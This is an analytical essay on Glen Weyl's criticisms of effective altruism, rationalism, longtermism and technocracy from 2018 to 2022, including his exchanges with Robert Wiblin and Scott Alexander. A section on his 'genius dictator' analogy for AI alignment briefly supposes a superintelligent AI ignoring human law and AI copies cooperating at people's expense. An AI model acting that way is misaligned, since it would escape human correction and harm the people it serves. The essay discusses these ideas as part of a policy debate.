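# Glen Weyl's criticisms of effective altruism and longtermism

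## The first criticisms: elite power and earning to give, 2018 to early 2019

Glen Weyl is an American economist who has publicly criticised effective altruism, longtermism and the rationalist community since 2018. He grew up in the San Francisco Bay Area, where he was a socialist activist before becoming a Republican and a devotee of the novelist Ayn Rand. He took a doctorate in economics at Princeton, held posts at Harvard and the University of Chicago, and then joined Microsoft. The company's profile of him, *E. Glen Weyl*, lists him as research lead of its Plural Technology Collaboratory. In 2018 he and the law professor Eric Posner published *Radical Markets*, a book of proposals for redesigning property and voting. One proposal was quadratic voting, under which a person's influence grows with the square root of what they spend. He then founded RadicalxChange, a nonprofit foundation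 surrounded by a loose network of activists, researchers, artists and entrepreneurs.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how money and careers can do the most good. Its typical questions, according to Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?*, include which charities improve human lives most per dollar and how to weigh the interests of future generations against those of present ones. Longtermism, one answer to the second question, is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Its supporters often pursue this by trying to reduce the risk of human extinction.

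The rationalist community is a network around blogs such as LessWrong and Slate Star Codex (now Astral Codex Ten) that studies how to reason well. It helped foster EA, and the two share many members, but EA also has a following on university campuses among people with little connection to technology. In *Why I was Wrong to Demonize Rationalism*, Weyl (2021) called the two communities "strongly associated" but distinct, and admitted that he had sometimes conflated them. In his early remarks, he often makes a charge against one group and repeats it a few minutes later against the other.

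Weyl's criticism reached print in November 2018, in the last paragraph of an essay he wrote with Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The essay, *Central Planning As Overfitting* (Buterin and Weyl 2018), was aimed mostly at economists. It proposed judging how centrally planned a scheme is by counting its "knobs", the settings that somebody has to choose. Buterin and Weyl argued that a scheme with many knobs, and little experience to guide how they are set, will work for the one case its designers had in mind and fail elsewhere, which statisticians call overfitting. Special interests can also rig such a scheme more easily, and ordinary people cannot understand it well enough to trust it. One of their examples was a United States auction of radio spectrum, whose designers used an elaborate and opaque computation to resolve conflicts between transmission rights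 when courts might have settled them.

Buterin and Weyl conceded that simplicity depends partly on the observer, and concluded that designers need historians and anthropologists as well as mathematicians. They wrote that people veer between extreme conservatism and dangerous utopianism without that balance, and gave economics, much blockchain design and the "rationalist" community as examples. They offered no evidence about rationalists.

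Weyl made the case at length three months later on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an EA organisation that gives career advice. Robert Wiblin, its director of research, interviewed him, and Wiblin and Harris (2019) published the transcript, *Glen Weyl on radical institutional reforms*, on 8 February. Most of the conversation concerned voting, property and blockchain, and the criticisms came towards the end. The audience was friendly. In RadicalxChange's *Why I Am not a Market Radical*, Weyl counted effective altruists and rationalists among the people keenest on his ideas.

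### Dispersed knowledge

Weyl began by telling Wiblin that rationalists talk and socialise mainly with people who accept the same practices as the right way to think about everything. He thought most useful knowledge comes from other sources, so a group that hears only its own kind of reasoning misses most of the relevant information.

This argument draws on Friedrich Hayek and James C. Scott. Hayek, an economist, held that no central planner could gather the scattered facts about wants and costs that market prices combine. Scott, a political scientist, made a similar case about governments in *Seeing Like a State*. He used the term "high modernism" for confidence in redesigning society from above by scientific plan, and thought it often did great damage because planners overlooked what local people knew. Weyl borrowed Scott's example of city planning. Planners wanted regular grids, with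 one zone for each use. Jane Jacobs, a critic of such plans in New York, noticed that coffee shops and other street life near people's homes give them a reason to watch the street, which makes it safer. Weyl complained that libertarians accept this sort of point when Hayek makes it about markets, but then assume that voters know nothing. He saw markets and politics as the same problem, since one person acting alone can do very little and most important decisions are collective.

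Wiblin objected that many voters get plain facts wrong in opinion surveys and go on to support policies that most people who have studied the subject think are bad. Weyl asked in reply what Wiblin knew about the candidates for local office where he lived. Wiblin, who could not vote there, knew nothing about them, and Weyl said he knew nothing about his own local candidates either. Weyl concluded that people attend to different things and that it is a mistake to divide them into the informed and the uninformed. He argued that institutions should let people weigh in where they have something to add, as he believes quadratic voting does.

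This shows that educated people are ignorant about a great deal, which few would dispute, but not, as Weyl wanted, that those who vote on a question are the ones who understand it. Wiblin objected that some people will never inform themselves and will still be very keen to vote. Weyl could reply only from experience. He said he had learned more from the people he met while talking about his book than from the intellectuals he usually dealt with, who had not expected Donald Trump to win in 2016. That is a decent reason to trust experts less, but weak evidence that other people knew better.

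Wiblin also thought high modernism was underrated. He credited it with modern agriculture, which produced far more food at far lower prices, as well as the census and the vaccination programmes that eradicated diseases, and he suspected Scott of picking the failures. Weyl partly agreed. He said decisions should emerge from "an appropriate level of organization", and that a society that breaks everything into small pieces loses the economies of scale that science provides. But he worried about planners who get no feedback. Facebook, he said, chose a set of measures and let its software maximise them. Its staff in the United States might notice harm to their own children, but the company had nobody in Myanmar to notice that the same software was contributing to killings there.

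After this exchange, the two men's disagreement was one of degree. Both accepted that some problems suit central expertise and others need local knowledge, but Weyl had no way to tell in advance which were which.

Weyl also had to defend his own schemes against the objection, which Wiblin relayed from the economist Arnold Kling, that he was just another social designer. Weyl replied that an undesigned society is not an option. If reformers leave the rules of property and voting alone, he argued, a Rockefeller or a Facebook will design the outcome for everyone else, and keeping power dispersed takes deliberate work. He added that his mechanisms leave the discretion with individuals, repeating his argument about knobs. That answers Kling only if the new rules are as simple and as hard to manipulate as Weyl believed, and he agreed elsewhere in the interview that nobody should apply them on a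 large scale before experimenting.

Wiblin asked whether all this rested on the principle that hierarchy is wrong in itself or on an empirical belief about how widely information is spread. Weyl chose the second. Evidence could therefore weaken his main reason for objecting, if it showed that a small group of experts could be relied on to know more about what helps people than those people do. When Wiblin asked what might change his mind, Weyl imagined a few people with the powers of the X-Men, or of the artificial minds in the film *Her*, and allowed that there would then be real questions about who should decide. He guessed that such beings would go off on their own. He did not suggest an ordinary test, such as a comparison of expert-led and locally led projects, which would have been more useful.

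### The claimed drift towards neoreaction

Weyl's second charge was that a closed group's socially anti-democratic attitude makes a politically anti-democratic one more likely. He argued that people who believe only they have access to the truth grow frustrated when nobody else follows their arguments, and over time can easily come to think that philosopher kings should rule. He compared the rationalists to a club of Esperanto speakers who spend their time complaining, in Esperanto, that nobody else speaks it.

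Weyl said this road can end in neoreaction, an obscure political movement with some wealthy sympathisers. Its adherents think the masses are incapable of dealing with public questions, so they want a small elite to own property and hold power through it. (According to Microsoft, Weyl later debated Curtis Yarvin, a prominent neoreactionary writer, on whether a "CEO dictator" should rule the United States.) Weyl granted that most rationalists would reject such politics, but claimed that "a very large number of people" had entered the community with ordinary views and gradually drifted towards neoreaction.

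Wiblin offered himself as a counterexample. He thought some people, himself included, were much better informed about politics than others, yet nothing appalled him more than neoreaction. Weyl replied that no social tendency is absolute, and that both a theory and the observed pattern supported him. The theory is plausible enough, but he named no one who fit the pattern and gave no count. Readers of the rationalist blogs who answer the community's surveys mostly place themselves on the left, which is some evidence against a large drift toward neoreaction. However, a survey taken at one time cannot show how anyone's views have changed, and it misses people who have left the community.

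The economist Robin Hanson, whom Weyl had used as an example, objected on his blog. Weyl had described *The Elephant in the Brain*, which Hanson wrote with Kevin Simler, as essentially a long complaint that other people will not talk about politics in Hanson's way. Hanson replied that only one of the book's ten applied chapters deals with politics, and that he and Simler recommended no style of talking. He also rejected Weyl's general claim, saying he saw no reason to expect mathematically minded people to be less democratic, because people with any style of thought can believe or deny that some people think much better than others.

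Hanson has the stronger argument about the book. On the general claim, he answered a slightly different argument from Weyl's. Weyl blamed isolation and the resentment it breeds, which could affect a group whatever its style of thought. But if isolation is the cause, Weyl needed to show that rationalists are more isolated than other intellectual circles and that more of them turn against democracy. By 2021 Weyl himself was describing rationalists and neoreactionaries as competitors for the same audience.

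### Money, power and feedback

Weyl then criticized EA proper, starting with what he described as a caricature. In it, people in the movement decide that they are rational and most others are not, and they deduce the right thing to do. They get money by persuading the rich or by getting rich themselves, perhaps in ways that do not bear much scrutiny, and use it to remake the world with little feedback from the people whose lives they change. He said he meant a tendency among some effective altruists, not all of them. The movement's pledges of lifetime donations already exceeded $1.5 billion, according to MacAskill (2019) in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*.

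Weyl thought the movement's own record supported him. Effective altruists had changed their minds many times in a few years and had recently begun to care about social stability and legitimacy. He thought they might have done so sooner if they had talked to a wider range of people. Wiblin, who had watched the changes happen, remembered a different order of events. He said effective altruists cared about institutions and the long-term future very early, and emphasized economic growth later as a concession to outsiders who found the long-term arguments strange. As they grew more confident in their unusual approach, they returned to preventing disasters. If Wiblin is right, listening to others had for a time pulled the movement away from the position Weyl now praised. Neither man produced documents to support his account, and Wiblin acknowledged that his version would be hard to see from outside.

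Asked for examples of the harm, Weyl gave two. The first was earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the income. He recalled an attitude around 80,000 Hours that it hardly mattered whether a job did good directly, so long as it paid well and the money went to charity. He thought this was factually wrong and sent an insensitive message about the movement's values. He also thought it ignored human psychology, because people who enter such a career tend to absorb its habits, and he said he knew many who had ended up in a bad place.

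Wiblin conceded part of this. He said 80,000 Hours had at first been too enthusiastic about earning to give and too blind to other considerations, but had dropped the crude version long before and had spent years telling people so. An article on its site discussed whether anyone should take a harmful job in order to donate. The staff had once worried that donors would lose their commitment, but Wiblin now worried less because he had seen many keep giving and few lapse. He noted, however, that the people who stay in touch with 80,000 Hours may be the ones who stay committed. The *EA Survey 2022* has better data but the same weakness. In it, 84.1% of respondents thought it likely that they would still be involved in three years, but its analysts warned that people who are leaving are less likely to fill in the survey. It also measured what people expected to do rather than what they later gave.

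Weyl's evidence was no firmer, and he then changed his argument. He said he was not sure how far EA had influenced the people he had in mind, and that some might have used it as a ruse, having always meant to do something else. So he asked effective altruists to treat their public advice as a "speech act", something that affects society whether or not it is true. He argued that plenty of people make their money by exploiting others, and that a respected movement gives them a cover story when it tells ambitious people to get rich first. Those who feel exploited may then turn against the movement.

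This is a better argument than the one about lapsed donors. It concerns people who were never sincere, so figures on how many sincere donors keep giving cannot refute it. It is also much harder to check, and Weyl named nobody who had used EA in this way. Almost any advice can serve as somebody's excuse, so the argument does not settle whether to give the advice. But it does identify a harm that a calculation of salary and donations would leave out, and that harm grows with the adviser's standing.

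Weyl's second example was heavy reliance on randomised controlled trials, field experiments in which researchers give a programme to some people or villages chosen at random and compare them with the rest. Weyl took part in many such trials himself and did not object to the method, but he thought effective altruists had for a time focused far more on what trials can measure than on building democratic institutions. He found this condescending towards the people they meant to help. He saw a similar centralising tendency in the Gates Foundation and wanted more back and forth between different centres of power. He added that the problem had mostly passed.

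Wiblin was lukewarm about trials too, partly because they can't be used to study nuclear war. But he defended them with two arguments from Weyl's own premise that knowledge is widely scattered. First, a well-run study can collect some of that knowledge, perhaps enough for a donor to do better than handing out cash. Second, outsiders who worry about paternalism have good reason to prefer malaria prevention to institutional reform, since they can keep people healthy and leave them to work out their politics for themselves. A donor who lacks local knowledge seems more likely to make mistakes when redesigning a country's institutions than when paying for malaria prevention. Weyl, who thinks development consists of social institutions, called this reasoning very capitalistic. But he accepted Wiblin's distinction between arriving with a finished plan for someone else's democracy and working on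 it with the people who live there. That narrows the dispute to how a donor goes about the work, and malaria prevention seems fairly safe from his criticism.

Weyl was least critical of the work that Wiblin cared about most. He said efforts to prevent global catastrophes such as nuclear war and pandemics were "a little bit better" because there was probably not much local knowledge to miss. In his view, these events are improbable, and people understand them only by spending a lot of time on them. He also thought the turn to longtermism was healthy, since people who worry about the whole system going badly wrong soon begin to think about legitimacy.

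The exemption follows from Weyl's argument about knowledge, and in early 2019 it meant his criticism did not apply to much of longtermism. But it does not address the other half of his complaint, which was about power. A small group may well know more than anyone else about how a pandemic could start and still have no mandate to decide what everyone should give up to prevent one. Neither Weyl nor Wiblin raised this in the interview.

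## The essay against technocracy and Scott Alexander's reply, August 2019 to January 2021

Six months after the interview, Weyl (2019) turned his scattered complaints into a general argument against technocracy in *Why I Am Not A Technocrat*. By technocracy he meant leaving most policy to experts trained in formal methods of optimising social outcomes, with the public able to judge the results but having little say in how the experts reach them. His examples included EA, AI alignment (the project of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend) and his own field, mechanism design, in which economists devise rules for things like auctions and elections. He thought outsiders were more likely to confuse RadicalxChange with technocracy than with any other ideology, and said most of its participants had once been technocrats.

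### The argument

Weyl's case comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Every formal system leaves out something important, and its designers cannot tell in advance what it is.
2. The omissions tend to follow the designers' social position, because people notice problems that affect others like themselves.
3. If the public judges only final outcomes, people suffer the damage before anybody corrects the design.
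4. Outsiders can catch mistakes earlier only if they understand the design.

Therefore designers should make their systems understandable to people outside their profession, even if the systems then perform less well on paper.

The opening premise is hard to deny, since a model that left nothing out would be as complicated as the world and therefore useless. Weyl supported it by observing that economists and engineers communicate with one another by writing papers and arguing in seminars, not through votes, "likes" and market prices. This suggests they know how much numbers leave out, yet numbers are mostly what they accept from the public. His example for social position was the financial crisis of 2008. He said regulators moved in the same social circles as bankers and had little contact with the overstretched borrowers who could have told them what was happening.

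His main example of errors being corrected too late was the famine in Soviet Ukraine in the early 1930s, which killed millions. In his account, Stalin's circle wanted all the grain Ukraine could spare and did not realise they were taking food and seed the population needed. They believed Ukrainian nationalists were distorting the reports of shortage, so they punished people who sent warnings, and fewer warnings came. The example depends on Stalin not having intended the deaths, but historians disagree about how far he did. It is also an odd argument for making policies easier to understand, because Ukrainian farmers understood that the state was taking their grain but had no power to stop it.

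Another of Weyl's examples counts partly against his argument. In the mid-twentieth century, governments relied on the Phillips curve, a historical relationship between unemployment and inflation, to manage employment, but in the 1970s both were high at once. Weyl blamed the social distance between planners and business people, who change their behaviour when policy changes. But Robert Lucas and Christopher Sims, whom he credited with explaining the failure, were economists who used formal models themselves.

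Weyl described design as a trade-off between three goals. Optimality is how well a system performs within its own model, fidelity is how closely that model matches the world, and legibility is how well outsiders can understand and criticise the system. He compared the combinatorial auctions that governments use to sell radio spectrum with property websites that post prices. In a combinatorial auction, companies bid for packages of licences, because a licence for one region may be worth more to a company that also holds the region next door. A computer works out which set of bids to accept. The auction takes account of this real link between the licences' values and can find the best allocation within its model, but a voter has almost no way to check the result. A property website may match houses to buyers less efficiently, but anybody can see when an asking price looks odd.

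Weyl wanted designers to give up only small amounts of legibility, and only when this brought large gains elsewhere and the public could soon catch up. He admitted that legibility is hard to measure. Under one proposed test of whether a mechanism is "obvious" to use, he said, chess would count as obvious and ordinary conversation as extremely complicated. As a remedy, he proposed that engineers share decisions with colleagues from the humanities and answer to a wide range of users. This is sensible advice, but if two designers each call their own scheme legible, they still have no agreed way to settle the matter.

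### The charges against effective altruism and AI alignment

Weyl now accused EA of the insularity he had attributed to rationalists in the interview. As evidence of the movement's high opinion of itself, he cited a leading EA organisation's top five career recommendations, of which two were to do research or support work within the movement and two were to work on AI alignment. The list does show that the movement was directing talented people towards itself, but not that the advice was wrong, since anyone who thinks a problem is neglected will tell people to work on it.

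He also argued that EA was undermining its own goals. He said its researchers had concluded that the greatest risks come from human activity, such as nuclear war or a totalitarian regime, and that better political institutions might be the best protection. Yet effective altruists had long regarded political work as lacking rigour. In his view, their "elitist, segregated, and condescending" philanthropy had also provoked a public backlash, part of a wider populist revolt that made those catastrophes more likely. If so, EA was adding significantly to the risks it had identified. The argument is consistent, but it needs evidence that the public had noticed EA at all in 2019 and that resentment of it had any effect on politics. For the backlash, Weyl linked to a book by Anand Giridharadas, a journalist who criticises elite philanthropy.

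Weyl saw AI alignment as an extension of the same problems. A small social group would write down its idea of the good and hand it to a very powerful machine. If some of the knowledge needed to do good can never be expressed in that group's formal language, the problem cannot be solved as the group has posed it. He compared it to a "genius dictator alignment problem", in which people try to make sure that a brilliant dictator serves the public. He argued that most people who believe in democracy would reject the question because they do not accept that there must be a dictator. They would judge a dictator's friendliness mainly by how much power she gave away.

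Weyl therefore wanted institutions that prevent any small group of people or AIs from holding extreme power. He also wanted AI systems to be legible, so that the people who deal with them know their goals and how they fail, even if this makes the systems somewhat less efficient. He feared that alignment researchers, by ignoring how widely dispersed useful knowledge is, would create the unfriendly AI they were trying to prevent.

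### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied in January 2021. Alexander (2021), in *Contra Weyl On Technocracy*, complained that Weyl had run together five separate questions:

- whether somebody plans a system from above or it evolves by itself;
- whether decisions follow a fixed rule or somebody's judgement;
- how democratic the government is;
- whether expert or popular opinion prevails;
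- whether planners consult the people a policy affects.

Alexander argued that Weyl's historical examples of technocrats did not fit Weyl's own definition. Robert Moses, who rebuilt much of New York, had no training in planning, and nobody tested a planned village against a control village before building Brasília, the Brazilian capital that Weyl cited as an example of technocratic arrogance. On this argument, their failures are weak evidence about randomised trials.

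Alexander also noticed that Weyl used "legibility" in the opposite sense to James C. Scott, whose work had influenced the essay. Scott uses the word to mean how well the state can read its population. Planners' schemes often seem clear and persuasive, while residents' objections are hard to put into words. If Scott is right, a plan the public can easily understand may still be a bad one.

Alexander argued that rules are useful because they limit people's discretion. Legislators who draw electoral districts themselves tend to draw bizarre shapes that favour their own party, while a program that divides a state into compact blocks has much less room for bias, and anyone can inspect it. He also cited a formula for diagnosing psychosis that did better than trained doctors. Doctors who had the formula and could overrule it usually still did worse than the formula alone. Alexander did not know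 whether that result carries over to politics.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks discretion is naturally humane. The rule still isn't neutral, because somebody must decide whether prisoners and non-citizens count towards a district's population. But a published rule gives critics something specific to challenge, which is close to what Weyl wanted from legibility.

Alexander's most damaging point was that Weyl had listed biological catastrophes, along with aliens and asteroids, among the extremely unlikely dangers that preoccupied EA, only a few months before COVID-19 appeared. By Alexander's figures, Open Philanthropy, a large funder aligned with EA, had spent almost $50 million on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness between 2014 and 2019. He credited this to EA's habit of estimating risks numerically, which Weyl had criticised. One pandemic cannot show that the estimates were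 accurate, and the amount spent doesn't show that the money did any good. Still, the movement had identified a danger that most people were neglecting, and Weyl had used it as an example of misplaced concern. In the interview, Weyl had been more willing to exempt such work from his criticism.

Alexander also checked an 80,000 Hours page that Weyl had linked to as evidence that effective altruists had recently begun to take political problems seriously. Alexander said the page only explains why the long-term future matters, which effective altruists had believed from the beginning. He said they had always counted totalitarianism among the risks but thought other problems were more neglected and easier to work on. This agrees with what Wiblin had told Weyl in the interview. Alexander added that if the movement had found and corrected a mistake, this would count in favour of its methods.

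Alexander also doubted Weyl's claim that there was a backlash against EA. He had heard complaints mostly from people with elite educations, such as Weyl and Giridharadas, and he pointed out that Bill Gates, who gives in a similar style, had an approval rating of 76%. Gates's popularity is only indirect evidence about EA, and a large, angry minority could still oppose him. But Weyl had offered less evidence, even though he was the one making the claim.

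### Weyl's answer

Alexander published Weyl's answer on his blog as *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*. Weyl began by conceding that he had been wrong or poorly informed on many points, especially about what rationalists believe. He did not defend the disputed link or his remark about biological risks.

Weyl objected to Alexander's treating him as an enemy of mechanisms, since he was best known for designing them. He said his essay criticized himself as much as anybody else. It was also a response to an economist's review of *Radical Markets* that, as he saw it, ridiculed simple designs and public engagement for falling short of the optimum. His complaint was about how experts get mechanisms adopted. He thought they should explain and justify them in terms that people with other values and ways of thinking can accept. In his view, one group can use the word "mechanism" to present its own way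 of reasoning as uniquely unbiased, and so avoid answering to anyone else.

Weyl returned to the American spectrum auction as a recent case of experts going wrong. In ProMarket's *How Market Design Economists Helped to Engineer a Mass Privatization* (2020), he had argued that broadcasters kept their licences through cheap, routine renewals, and that the law authorising the auction turned this custom into a property right they could sell. He said the compromise grew out of technical talks between the regulator and the broadcasters' lobby, with little public debate. One of the economists he blamed replied in Digitopoly's *The Market Design Community and the Broadcast Incentive Auction* (2020) that Weyl had no evidence for calling it a privatisation, and that Congress's decision to hold an auction had made large payments to broadcasters inevitable. Congress's role makes this a less clear case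 of experts bypassing democracy than Weyl suggested, although legislators can pass a law without understanding it.

Alexander read the ProMarket article and still could not tell which side was right about the auction. Weyl could say that a design an intelligent reader cannot assess is exactly what he was warning about. Alexander argued instead that Weyl, who had spotted the flaws, was himself a better-informed technocrat, and that a public debate would probably have turned into party slogans.

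Weyl also disputed two of the successes that Alexander had credited to technocracy, including school desegregation in the United States, which he said followed decades of community activism. A blogger made the same objection in *On Scott contra Weyl* and added that the planners of the interstate highways, another of Alexander's examples, had changed routes in response to protests. Alexander, who by this stage was using "technocracy" in a different sense from Weyl, replied that activists often demand intervention from above, so a popular movement behind a policy does not make it less technocratic.

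The other disputed success was the response to COVID-19. Weyl argued that Taiwan had done best, with a response led in part by its digital minister, Audrey Tang, who had returned to Taiwan after being "immersed in and repulsed by" Silicon Valley's rationalist movement. Alexander, a rationalist for ten years, had never come across Tang in the community, and noted that Tang seemed to have been in California around 2000, before the community existed. Taiwan also relied heavily on border controls, mask rationing and contact tracing, which health officials ran in a fairly conventional way. Taiwan is decent evidence that a government can combine expert management with public participation, but much weaker evidence that participation explains its success, because Weyl did not compare it with other countries that imposed similar controls.

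### Testing the genius dictator analogy

Alexander refused to discuss the AI section, saying it would be kinder to everyone to pass over it. In his answer, Weyl referred readers to *AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology*, an article he had written in 2020 with Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality. Lanier and Weyl treat AI as a way of thinking rather than as a particular technology.

Other rationalists did reply to the section. They pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of alignment research, had proposed in 2004 that a powerful AI should act on what humanity as a whole would want after fuller reflection, and had never proposed aligning it with the wishes of rationalists. They also said that legibility was not new to the field, since alignment researchers were already trying to make AI systems' workings understandable. These replies refute the suggestion that the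 researchers wanted to serve themselves. They answer the concern about the researchers' narrowness less fully, because a few specialists would still have to write the procedure for working out what humanity wants.

Weyl's claim that the problem is insoluble goes too far. It assumes that researchers must fully define the good in advance. An AI that asks when it is unsure, and lets people correct it or switch it off, could manage with incomplete instructions, much as a good employee does. Building an AI that reliably does this may be very difficult, but the limits of formal knowledge do not prove it impossible.

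The analogy is more useful as a warning about power. An AI that obeys its owner could make the owner a dictator and still meet the definition of alignment, so working only on obedience leaves out a large part of the problem.

But the analogy is weaker when Weyl uses it to argue that institutions matter more than alignment. Human dictators need soldiers and tax collectors, who can desert or refuse orders. The rationalists who replied to Weyl argued that a superintelligent AI able to build its own advanced machinery would need no such help and could ignore human law. *Noosphere89's Shortform*, a pseudonymous forum post, extends the worry to a whole economy. Selfish people can live together under capitalism without sharing values, partly because they need one another's labour. If AI makes human labour worth little or nothing, whoever controls the machines may profit from breaking the rules that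 protect everyone else. This is a conjecture, but it suggests that Weyl's institutions may depend on human labour keeping its value.

Even if power were spread among many AIs, each would still have to do what people want. If thousands of firms ran copies of the same model, the copies would all share its flaws, and different models might cooperate at people's expense. Weyl's test of a friendly dictator is whether she gives up her power. An AI that could keep control would reliably pass that test only if someone had already solved much of the alignment problem, which Weyl wanted to set aside. He would still be right that alignment is not enough, because people could misuse obedient machines. But he said little about the institutions that would stop them, except that they would be the same sorts that restrain extreme capitalist or state power.

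### The charge that Weyl is a technocrat

Some readers found it strange that an economist who designs voting systems would make this argument. In a forum thread with the same title as the essay, *Why I Am Not a Technocrat*, one commenter classed RadicalxChange as "Technocrats who don't want to be called that."

Weyl had already largely admitted that his criticism applied to his own work. At the end of his essay, he wrote that he could add much of *Radical Markets* to his list of examples and that he planned to publish a critique of the book. He said he had come to see the limits of technocracy only through public conversations about his ideas and by watching some of their consequences. A charge of hypocrisy is therefore misplaced, and a fairer question is whether his later work differs in kind from the work he condemned.

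*Why Glen Weyl is a technocrat*, a forum post written after the exchange, bases its case on the pandemic plan that Weyl helped to develop at Harvard in 2020. The post criticises the plan for omitting the words "mask", "vaccine" and "uncertainty" from its key points, and for calling for 100,000 new staff to trace contacts and carry out tests. Some of this criticism may be fair, although a list of missing words is a crude way to judge a plan. But the post uses "technocracy" to mean reliance on officials and expert judgement under uncertainty. Weyl objected to experts who do not explain themselves, and a proposal to hire contact tracers is easy to explain.

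Quadratic voting is harder for Weyl to defend. Voters express what they care about as a number, which is the kind of thin, formal input he accused technocrats of preferring to conversation. They can learn the rule in a few minutes, but have to trust the mathematics that is supposed to make it fair. Weyl's best defence is that the rule is short enough for people to argue about and adapt. In the comments under his answer to Alexander, he said the same of the spectrum licences he favoured, whose basic idea fits into one sentence. Economists, by contrast, had needed about five years to find the main weaknesses in the auction design he opposed.

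That makes the distinction one of degree, and Weyl never said how simple a design has to be. When pressed in the same comments, he agreed that he should define the difference more precisely and asked whether Alexander would ignore it until then. *It's like poetry, they rhyme*, a forum post comparing the exchange with an earlier debate between Lanier and Yudkowsky, concludes that neither side had a good way to define the distinction. A commenter on the post complained that Weyl had listed names instead of attempting a definition. The difference between a posted price and a combinatorial auction suggests that the distinction can be real even if it is loose.

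Weyl's remedy also depends on people wanting to take part. *On Scott contra Weyl* calls his diagnosis sensible but doubts that they would, because most citizens find policy boring and British governments had often used suggestion boxes to little effect. Suggestion boxes are one of the least inviting ways to consult people, so their failure is weak evidence against better methods. Even so, legibility helps only if someone outside the profession makes the effort to look.

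## A partial retraction and a comparison with religion, 2021 to 2022

After his exchange with Alexander, Weyl kept attacking rationalists in 2021, in his own Twitter posts and by sharing other people's hostile articles. On 5 October he published *Why I was Wrong to Demonize Rationalism*, which said the attacks had gone against his principles. He wrote that he also had important differences with religious fundamentalists and ethno-nationalists but had never singled them out in the same way. He blamed guilt and shame, mainly over having once thought much like rationalists.

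At the time, he had justified the attacks by arguing that the technology industry, especially Silicon Valley, had become the world's greatest unaccountable concentration of power. He saw rationalists as the purest example of it, thought the public underestimated their role in it, and feared that RadicalxChange would develop in the same way.

By October Weyl thought he had confused rationalists with Silicon Valley. Rationalists gather around blogs, meet-ups and teaching organisations such as the Center for Applied Rationality, while Silicon Valley consists of companies and investors whose people, in his view, care on average much less about ideas and more about getting rich. He withdrew his equation of the two and, to a lesser extent, of rationalism with EA. He also took back the tone of his attacks, calling exaggerations of the group's power and hints of conspiracy "basically hateful".

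Weyl kept much of his criticism. He was more alarmed about the technology industry than before, and his distaste for most rationalist writing had grown. He still found many of the arguments in the articles he had shared reasonable but did not say which, so it is unclear whether he still believed, for example, that large numbers of rationalists drift into neoreaction. A few dozen of the most cited blog posts gave him the impression that rationalists draw on a narrower range of thinkers than a typical Stanford student has to read. He called the essay "more a confession and warning than an apology" and addressed the warning to RadicalxChange members who might be tempted to copy him.

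He now saw rationalists as possible allies in limiting the race to invest in AI capabilities. They worried about the dangers of technology while most people around them were optimistic, and they would listen to unfamiliar ideas put in their own terms. He expected less help from them in reducing Silicon Valley's social power. Even on AI the alliance was awkward, because some of the people most worried about the technology had also helped fund the companies building it, hoping that careful developers would succeed first.

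Weyl also changed his account of neoreaction. In the 2019 interview he had described it as a place where rationalists end up. He now thought rationalists and neoreactionaries were competing to supply the ideology of younger people in Silicon Valley, and that they mixed socially because rationalists feared losing their audience. He offered no more evidence for this than he had for the earlier claim, though it fits better with the very long rebuttal of neoreaction that Alexander had published in 2013. But rationalists would only have to compete for their audience if some of it might leave for neoreaction, so Weyl had softened his earlier charge without quite dropping it.

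### EA and longtermism as a faith

Weyl discussed EA and longtermism at more length in *Glen Weyl on Pluralism, Radical Markets, and Social Technology*, an interview with Fin Moorhouse and Luca Righetti on the podcast Hear This Idea. The episode came out on 9 March 2022, five months after the retraction, but they recorded it earlier. Weyl spoke of *Why I Am a Pluralist* (Weyl 2022), which he published on 10 February, as still to come. Moorhouse also referred to the podcast's previous interview, which came out on 1 February, so they probably recorded this one around the turn of the year, after the retraction.

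Weyl told the hosts that he thought of these communities roughly as he thought of religions. At its best, he said, a religion gives people company, a reason to improve themselves and some answers about the purpose of life. It can also make them narrow, and it becomes dangerous when it claims to cover everything or seeks "supreme earthly power". He said he had been much more negative about EA and longtermism when he thought they were political projects.

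Weyl compared groups by what they ask their members to agree about. In his account, Black Lives Matter and RadicalxChange have a limited set of political goals that a stranger can grasp quickly, and their supporters can disagree about almost everything else. Religions say more about what exists, how people can know it and how they should live. He put EA with the religions because of how it had dealt with doubt. Effective altruists began by telling people what to do and then became less sure of the advice. Weyl thought that, rather than conclude that the project was misconceived, they fell back on claiming to know the right way to look for the answer, even if they didn't know the answer itself.

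That is a shrewd description of the movement, but it partly fits RadicalxChange too. Earlier in the interview, Weyl had defined democracy as "an attitude of epistemic peership to a wide range of people", meaning that one treats them as equals in knowledge. This is a view about how to know things, and many people who are happy to vote in elections would reject it. People can also give to a malaria charity that effective altruists recommend without accepting the movement's theory of knowledge.

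Moorhouse was not convinced either, because religions depend on faith and he could not see what effective altruists took on faith. He said he would prefer a church whose priest admitted that nobody knew which God to worship and that they were still running experiments to the usual kind. Weyl answered that such religions exist, such as the Baha'i faith and Unitarian Universalism, and that he had belonged to several such communities. He added that anyone who has read the philosopher David Hume knows that all reasoning starts from something unproved. Moorhouse replied that an article of faith means something more substantial than trusting that the future will resemble the past. He was right. Hume's standard would make physics a faith too, so Weyl needed to show that longtermists assume much more than other people do.

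### Forecasts of transformative AI

His example was AI. He said that Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped found EA, asks readers of his book on existential risk to take transformative AI seriously because experts in the field expect it. Weyl was not sure that they did, and he asked what their opinion was based on. He thought it came down to assumptions about the nature of intelligence that certain circles accept and the wider society does not. In his view, these assumptions had nothing like the evidence that supports climate change. The forecasts also reminded him of prophecy, because people kept predicting a speculative event of great importance that kept failing to occur.

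When Moorhouse pointed out that something can still happen after many failed predictions, Weyl agreed and said the same was true of the Second Coming of Jesus. He did not understand how people who believed in one could laugh at the other. If he objected to anything, he said, it was this dismissiveness toward other ways of making sense of the world.

Moorhouse conceded that nobody could have the same kind of evidence about an unbuilt machine as about the climate. But he said people still have to either give up or make sensible guesses, and he did not think guessing amounted to faith. Weyl replied that people with different personalities respond to different arguments. Most people who respond to Catholic teaching will not respond in the same way to arguments about AI, he said, and vice versa. In his view, calling one of these groups "reasonable" mainly praises it. He preferred conclusions that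 make sense to people who think in many different ways.

Weyl is probably right about the personalities, but that is not evidence about whether the arguments about AI are sound. It is sensible to ask for wide acceptance before a whole society has to pay for something, but wide acceptance is a poor test of truth because new discoveries usually have few believers at first.

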